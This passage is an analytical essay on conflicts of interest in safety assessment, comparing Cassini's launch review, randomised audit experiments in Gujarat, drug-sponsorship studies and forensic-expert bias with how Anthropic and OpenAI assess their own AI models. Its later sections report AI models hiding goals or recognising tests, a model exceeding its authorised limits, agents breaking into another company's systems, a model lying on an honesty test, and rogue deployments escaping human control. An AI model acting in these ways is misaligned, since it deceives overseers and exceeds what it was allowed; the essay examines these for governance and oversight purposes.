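The orbiter's loss does little, however, to show how close Cassini came to disaster. The orbiter was meant to pass close to Mars but arrived about 170 kilometres too low. An error of that size would still have left Cassini hundreds of miles above the Earth. Until shortly before the flyby, NASA had also kept Cassini on a path that would miss the Earth by thousands of kilometres, so that a dead or uncontrollable spacecraft would probably not hit it. The chance of re-entry may well have been below one in a million, even though NASA had no good grounds for part of its calculation.

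### What the launch panel did

NASA needed White House approval to launch Cassini. A 1977 presidential directive required this for any launch carrying that much plutonium, and a panel from several agencies had to review the safety analysis first. These requirements complicate Johnson's use of Cassini as an example of an agency deciding for itself whether its work is safe enough.

The Department of Energy, which supplied the generators, was responsible for that analysis. The panel's coordinators came from NASA, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the Environmental Protection Agency, with technical advice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They wrote their own evaluation for the White House. The president's science adviser, John Gibbons, concluded that the scientific benefits outweighed the risks and approved the launch on 3 October 1997, twelve days before it took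 place.

This was a real check because someone outside NASA weighed the benefits against the danger and could have refused the launch. But the review panel was not independent, since NASA and the department supplying the plutonium both had seats on it. The panel could advise against a launch but not forbid one. By October 1997, NASA had already built the spacecraft and moved it to the launch site, so a refusal would have been very expensive.

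NASA had published the 3-in-a-trillion figure in 1995, so reviewers had two years to challenge it. If they did, it did not change the decision. The panel was also badly placed to find the weakness that destroyed the Mars orbiter. The same NASA laboratory managed both missions, but no such panel reviewed the orbiter because it carried no plutonium generator. To judge the chance of a navigation error on Cassini, reviewers needed to examine how the laboratory and its contractors checked each other's work on every mission, including those without plutonium.

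### Limits fixed in advance

Gibbons had no numerical limit to apply. In August 2019 President Trump signed NSPM-20, a memorandum that set numerical limits for future launches. It limited the chance that an accident would expose any member of the public to a given dose of radiation, measured in rem. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

| Dose to any member of the public | Highest permitted probability |
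|---|---|
| 0.025 to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

This is close to the advance limit that Kent had asked for, and an agency can design a spacecraft to meet it.

However, the limits protect the most exposed person and take no account of how many people an accident would reach. NASA's 5,000 predicted deaths from Cassini were spread over 5 billion people, an average risk of one in a million each. By a common rule of thumb, one rem adds about one in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so the average dose would have been:

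1/1,000,000 ÷ 1/2,000 = 0.002 rem

That is less than a tenth of the smallest dose in the table. People near falling debris could have received much more, and the limits would have applied to them. But thousands of deaths from tiny doses across the world would not by themselves have breached any limit.

The memorandum also changed who approves launches. It sorted them into three tiers by radioactive material and risk, and reserved presidential approval for the most dangerous. For other government missions, the head of the sponsoring agency could approve the launch, even when the spacecraft carried a large plutonium generator. For launches in the higher tiers, a standing board from several agencies, including NASA, would check the safety analysis for gaps.

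NASA's administrator could therefore approve some missions that would once have gone to the White House. The fixed limits are meant to make up for this, but they constrain an agency only if its estimates are realistic. An agency that puts the chance of a software error at 3 in a trillion will easily meet a limit of one in 100,000, so the board's willingness to reject such an estimate matters more than the limit.

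## Experiments on whether a reviewer's interests change the findings

None of the bomb, collider, reactor and spacecraft cases proves that a conflict of interest caused an error. Usually there was only one full assessment before the decision, and no disinterested group worked on the same problem, so a biased answer would look just like an ordinary mistake. Researchers have measured the effect of conflicts of interest in other fields, where many reviewers do similar work and researchers can compare their answers or check them against the truth.

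### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the ordinary system, a factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimneys, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The auditors had good reasons to be honest, because they needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

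In practice, a factory could shop around for an auditor who would report what it wanted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were paid so much less than this that many were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

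The four economists worked with the regulator to design a different system, and tested it in 2009 and 2010 with a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
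| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

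Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some plants in the ordinary system without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

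Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so favouritism wasn't the only cause of the inaccurate reports. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring properly.

In the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23.4 percentage points:

28.8% − 23.4% = 5.4%

This is a reduction of about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

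In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the findings, rather than that the new system attracted more honest auditors.

The plants with the new system also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the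 comparison group, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

### Independence or checking?

The trial tested the four changes together because the sample was too small to test them separately, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Only the bonus started at a different time. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trends, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the bonus started at every plant in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

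There is weaker evidence that the repeat checks mattered too. Auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. Higher pay alone probably did little, because without checks an auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented readings.

Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to work best together. Random assignment wouldn't stop an auditor from taking a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and auditors hired by the plants would still want a reputation for leniency even if their readings were checked. In every audit market the researchers knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and frontier AI companies often choose their own outside evaluators too. The trial supports changing that arrangement, but it doesn't show that having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator would be enough.

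### Drug companies and their trials

The evidence from medicine covers far more studies, but most of it is not experimental. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

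The review reports risk ratios, which here means the proportion of sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the corresponding proportion of other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
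| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did:

50% × 1.27 = 63.5%

Findings about harms are the closest match to a safety assessment, but only four papers covered them, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies were worse designed. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader who graded the studies with a standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said in Medical Xpress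 (2017) that no standard tool counted sponsorship itself as a source of bias.

Sponsored studies were less likely than unsponsored ones to reach conclusions that agreed with their results (risk ratio 0.83). The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary was similarly more reassuring than its calculations justified.

### Better drugs or hidden trials?

A company might get better results simply because it pays for trials of drugs it already has reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests this by comparing trials of the same sets of psychiatric drugs that had different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

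Across the drugs in one study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. The comparison held constant both the drug and its rivals, because companies tended to test better drugs and choose weaker rivals. Differences in trial length, doses and patients did not explain the gap. Most of it came from publication bias, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

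Selection can also produce an excess of positive results for innocent reasons. *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results* examines why drug companies get so many positive results in the last stage of testing before approval. Taking only promising drugs to that stage explains almost all of the excess for large companies, but some of it remains unexplained for small ones.

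Trial registration hasn't removed the association between industry funding and favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The sample included only highly cited trials, though, and trials of successful products may be cited more.

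Choosing which finished work to release can cause publication bias even when every calculation is honest. Developers have also withheld risk assessments. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission didn't publish its alarming 1960s update on reactor accidents.

### Experts who think one side has hired them

A randomised experiment on court experts comes closer to the judgements in a risk assessment. Opposing lawyers' experts often disagree about how dangerous an offender is, but this may be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues, separated the effect of that choice from the effect of working for one side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders, and randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution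 and others for the defence.

The experts all scored the same four case files with the same two standard tests. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap between the groups reached 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect for a belief about who was paying (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, 2013). Murrie and Boccaccini add in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that the experts generally knew this kind of bias existed but often didn't think it affected them.

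Not every expert gave biased scores, and Murrie believed most people in the field try to be objective. These experts had no long relationship with the side they thought had hired them, whereas most of the physicists who reviewed the colliders had much stronger ties to the field whose machines they were judging.

### When advisers admit the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy when one is hard to avoid, can make advice worse. Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes their experiment, in which 146 students acted as advisers or estimators and tried to judge the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could handle each jar for as long as they liked, while estimators saw it for only ten seconds and relied on an adviser's written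 suggestion.

Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In the conflicted groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the incentive, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

Cain and his two co-authors proposed two reasons. Advisers who have given a warning may feel morally free to slant their advice further, and they may also exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. The researchers examined both reasons in further experiments, published in 2011.

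The result for advisers held up when Sunita Sah directly replicated the main 2011 experiment in 2019. FORRT's database of replications records the attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Like the original researchers, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed how the people receiving the advice behaved. But in her experiments in other settings, published in 2018, advisers gave less biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

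Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harmful effects. They reply that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They may be right, but Cain is defending his own earlier finding.

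The experiments suggest that a declaration of interests should not make readers trust a risk assessment more. Disclosure is still useful, because without it outsiders might never learn that a reviewer has a stake in the project.

### When nobody can check the answer

The Gujarat trial could measure bias because a second team could return to the same chimney and take another reading. Nobody can do this with the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts the risk at one in a million a year when it is really one in 100,000. The expected number of disasters over 30 years would be:

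Developer's figure: 30 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00003

True figure: 30 × 1/100,000 = 0.0003

In both cases the technology would almost certainly run safely for the whole period, so the developer would seem to have been right. Ruling out the higher risk with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 years without a disaster.

Part of the Gujarat reform relied on knowing the truth, so it could not be used here. Governments could assign reviewers at random and pay them from a central fund, but they could not give a bonus for an accurate estimate of the chance that a collider will destroy the Earth. They could pay someone to repeat the analysis, but that would produce a second opinion rather than a measurement, and a second reviewer from the same field might have the same bias.

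Nobody knows how large the bias is in developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. The 1.27 from the drug studies and the 80% from Gujarat give no basis for correcting a developer's risk estimate. The bias could be larger in these assessments because the assessors have little fear of being proved wrong. It could also be smaller, since the collider physicists published their reasoning and would have died in the disaster too, while the Gujarat auditors often made up numbers for a client.

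Some parts of a risk assessment can still be checked. Engineers can count how often pumps fail, and outsiders can repeat a calculation. It is much harder to check whether the assessor has left out an important accident or chosen a reasonable limit on risk.

The experiment on court experts didn't depend on knowing how dangerous the offenders really were, so a similar experiment could also test reviewers of safety reports. Researchers could give the same report to two groups of qualified reviewers, telling one group that the developer had hired them and the other that its opponents had. A gap between the groups' estimates would show that the employer mattered, but not which group was closer to the truth. The experiment would also miss the effects of loyalty and conviction built up over a career, because experimenters can't assign those at random.

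## How Anthropic and OpenAI assess their own models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They assess catastrophic risks far more often than the collider laboratories did. Anthropic published safety findings for three new releases between 24 July and 22 September 2026. It tests, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

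### From safety framework to system card

Each company has a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests each new model, then decides whether it has reached a threshold and whether to release it. It also publishes a system card, a report on the model that includes the company's safety findings. Some recent laws require companies to publish a framework and follow it, but the companies still write it themselves.

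Anthropic publishes system cards and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the dangers of its models taken together. The table shows who makes each judgement under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.

| Step | Who judges |
|---|---|
| Write or change the policy and its thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes, and the board approves them |
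| Test a model | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Decide whether it has reached a threshold | Anthropic |
| Write the Risk Report | Anthropic's experts, usually with comments from outsiders it trusts |
| Decide whether the benefits justify the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Decide what to leave out of the public version | Anthropic |
| Review the report from outside | Reviewers whom Anthropic selects |

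Anthropic's own people make every judgement that comes before outside review. The company's policy requires a full outside review only if the public report omits too much for a reader to judge it properly and Anthropic has concluded that the model has reached its threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

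Under the policy, a reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Few of the people who write and approve the report could meet that standard, because AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares.

Anthropic has some internal checks. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Once a year, an outside firm also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

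### What Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

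Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reached the second conclusion partly by comparing the model with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. It had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it thought ruled out CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. This is a sensible way to save work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it may well be wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

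Another threshold concerns AI research itself, because a model that sped it up dramatically could bring on all the other dangers sooner. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold reached if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more hardware and better methods normally make AI training nine times more powerful each year, so the doubled rate would be:

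9 × 9 = 81 times in one year

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its measurements showed no sustained doubling. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, examined the same question under an agreement that let Anthropic edit METR's summary.

These judgements leave a lot of room for opinion. In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter article about the model Anthropic released in July, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company's tests of how well a model works by itself had become too easy to be informative, and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". In February, Anthropic (2026) had similarly admitted that ruling out the research threshold for an earlier model took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Johnson's argument about long chains of reasoning applies here, since a preference for releasing the model could affect the answer at each subjective choice.

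The Opus 5.5 card also contains unflattering results. In tests of the model acting as an agent without its usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is more flattering, and begins its account of safety with the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment test. The Reactor Safety Study also put its most reassuring material where most people would read it.

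### How low is "low"?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised the rating after disclosing incidents involving its models. The Brookhaven reviewers withdrew some of their claims under criticism, but they never said that the danger was greater than they had thought.

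The word "low" could reasonably describe a probability of one in 1,000 or one in a million, a thousandfold difference in expected fatalities, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's models meet any of Kent's limits. This vagueness is excusable because nobody has a good method for calculating such a probability. A vague word is better than NASA's 3 in a trillion, which was precise but had little evidence to support it. But a vague rating is also hard to prove wrong, which benefits the developer.

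Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the rating with eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models and its tests of them. It thinks each reason alone would justify calling such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its conclusion is stronger than any single reason supports.

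That is legitimate if the four arguments would fail independently, but they may not. If models can hide their goals, they could have misled Anthropic both in tests of current models and in its experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Calogero raised the same doubt about independence when his colleague wanted to multiply the probabilities from theory and cosmic rays.

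The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well notice mistakes that people missed, but nobody could rely on its review if it were misaligned in the way the report is meant to rule out.

### Moving the thresholds

Kent wanted society to set the limit on risk before anyone proposed an experiment. Anthropic sets its own limits and can revise them while developing the models they apply to. It issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It changed the definition of the AI research threshold in April and July, and that of the CB-2 threshold in May. In September, it judged that Opus 5.5 had reached neither threshold.

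Under Anthropic's July change, it does not count as reaching the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might continue. This is reasonable, but the change made the threshold harder to reach, and the threshold also helps determine when the company must seek an outside review. Outsiders don't have the measurements to work out whether the older wording would have changed the result for Opus 5.5.

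The timing of an earlier change looks worse. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic revised its stricter security standard, known as ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger.

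The same decision also counts in Anthropic's favour. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the company applied the stricter measures before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed them. An assessor looking for an excuse not to apply them could have waited for a clearer result.

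Anthropic has also judged its own compliance. In October 2024 it voluntarily disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It decided that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic itself found the breach, judged it harmless and then relaxed the rule.

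### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

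Anthropic now promises to delay in only two cases. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

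Anthropic says it gave up the pledge because a pause by one company might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before it ever had to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety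 work.

Few insiders in these cases have described a conflict of interest so plainly. Karnofsky argues that people will be more honest about a danger if admitting it doesn't shut down their company. He may be right, but this also makes it easier for the company to go ahead once it has admitted the danger. In Gujarat, economists dealt with a similar temptation by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors, while factories that broke the limits still faced penalties.

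Gallagher notes that two policy researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk, so its reviewers had strong views of their own, but anyone can check their finding by comparing the old and new versions of the policies.

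### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

A company can also keep its policy but interpret it generously. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a decision the company described in the system card as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Gallagher, writing for the group, argues that the High rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

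OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's account of its original intention may be accurate, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm by itself. But without a good measure of autonomy, the company could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex qualified for the exemption. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities cautiously, but it then resolved the doubt about safeguards in the way that allowed the release. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

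A numerical limit might not have prevented this. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Kent's proposal to agree on a limit in advance would have the same weakness if the developer decided which projects the limit covered.

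### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's strongest defence comes from later in 2026. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

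This finding was inconvenient for OpenAI because it limited what the company could sell and showed governments that the company had built something dangerous. But OpenAI also decided that its restrictions were good enough, and outside critics of the rating had only two days to respond before the release began.

On 28 September Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI's own assessment stopped a major product, whereas neither Brookhaven nor CERN ever postponed a collider because of its own safety review.

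The decision doesn't show how OpenAI would have acted under less pressure. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and a second such incident would have been very expensive, so caution may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. Outsiders also don't know how often the company has released models after similar test results. Even before Astra, Mowshowitz had described an OpenAI system card in *GPT 5.5* as stingy compared with Anthropic's much longer ones.

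### Measuring risk against competitors

Some frameworks also let a company weaken its safeguards because of what its competitors do. Williams and colleagues counted six companies whose frameworks referred, at least implicitly, to competitors' models when judging risk. In 2023, Anthropic's framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024.

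In April 2025, OpenAI added its own provision allowing it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but doubt that a company can show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. A company may also overrate its own precautions and underrate a competitor's, and both mistakes would make it easier to justify the result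 it wants.

Even with perfect information, the total risk might rise. The terrorist might not know about the weaker model, might find it hard to use, or might do more harm by combining the two. The argument is worse still for misalignment, because every extra model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is:

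1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

Small increases can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies act in turn, and each accepts a 5% increase over the level of risk it finds:

1.05^6 ≈ 1.34

The total risk has risen by about a third, though no company approved more than 5%.

This resembles the asteroid test, which compared a collider's risk with a natural one, but a collider laboratory's actions don't affect the risk from asteroids. When AI companies compare themselves with each other, a company that lowers its safeguards gives the others a weaker standard to meet. Williams and colleagues write that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

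Anthropic's current policy addresses part of this criticism. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain in the report what it knows about its competitors and how that affected the decision. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. But its staff would still make the comparison, often with limited information about competitors' models.

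### Compared with the collider reviews

The financial conflict is much larger for AI companies than it was for the laboratories. The physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's collider owned no share of it, whereas people who help decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release can personally gain or lose a fortune. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

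Outsiders also have less time and less evidence than critics of the collider reviews had. Critics of CERN's 2008 review had almost three months before the collider was due to start, which was already too short. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card on the day it released the model. Kent could find the mistakes in the Brookhaven report by reading it, because the physicists had published their assumptions and calculations, but much of the evidence about an AI model consists of training records and test results that only the company holds.

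The best argument for letting the companies assess their own models is that they can examine a model before anyone else, can test versions without safeguards, and employ many of the people who know how to do this work. Some of their findings have also worked against their own interests. With Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic temporarily made its cyber safeguards stricter than it wanted, which blocked more legitimate requests. Still, Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, after rating or treating them as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Of the decisions covered here, only the one on GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model from the public.

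AI companies have one advantage over the collider physicists because they can learn from smaller failures. Physicists had no minor strangelet accidents to study, but a company can watch its models misbehave in tests and in use, and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk within two months. This evidence can reveal common faults without showing how likely they are to combine into a catastrophe, a limit that also applied to counting pump failures in reactors.

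The companies are also more willing to admit that a risk exists. CERN officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero, whereas Anthropic commits to explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Kent had noticed that the collider laboratories never made that argument. Making it is more honest, but the company then has a stake in two judgements. It must estimate the danger and also decide how much danger other people should accept in return for the benefits, many of which go to the company itself. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one member of his staff normally decide how much danger is acceptable.

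## Outside assessments of frontier AI companies

Outsiders also assess frontier AI companies. A few have a company's permission to see private models and records, while others rely on what the companies publish. How well an assessment works as a check depends on who chose the assessor, who paid, what the assessor could see, who could edit the findings and what happened afterwards.

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's claims about automated research, used to accept terms that left the developer largely in control. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI ran those tests and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI kept the review's scope narrow, and under a nondisclosure agreement METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

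### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had much more freedom a few months later, when it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, such as writing and running software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission.

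Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so an assessment made at release can come too late. METR instead assessed all the companies from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were releasing anything. This also avoided the pressure of a launch date, which CERN's reviewers had worked under in 2008.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. The companies also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

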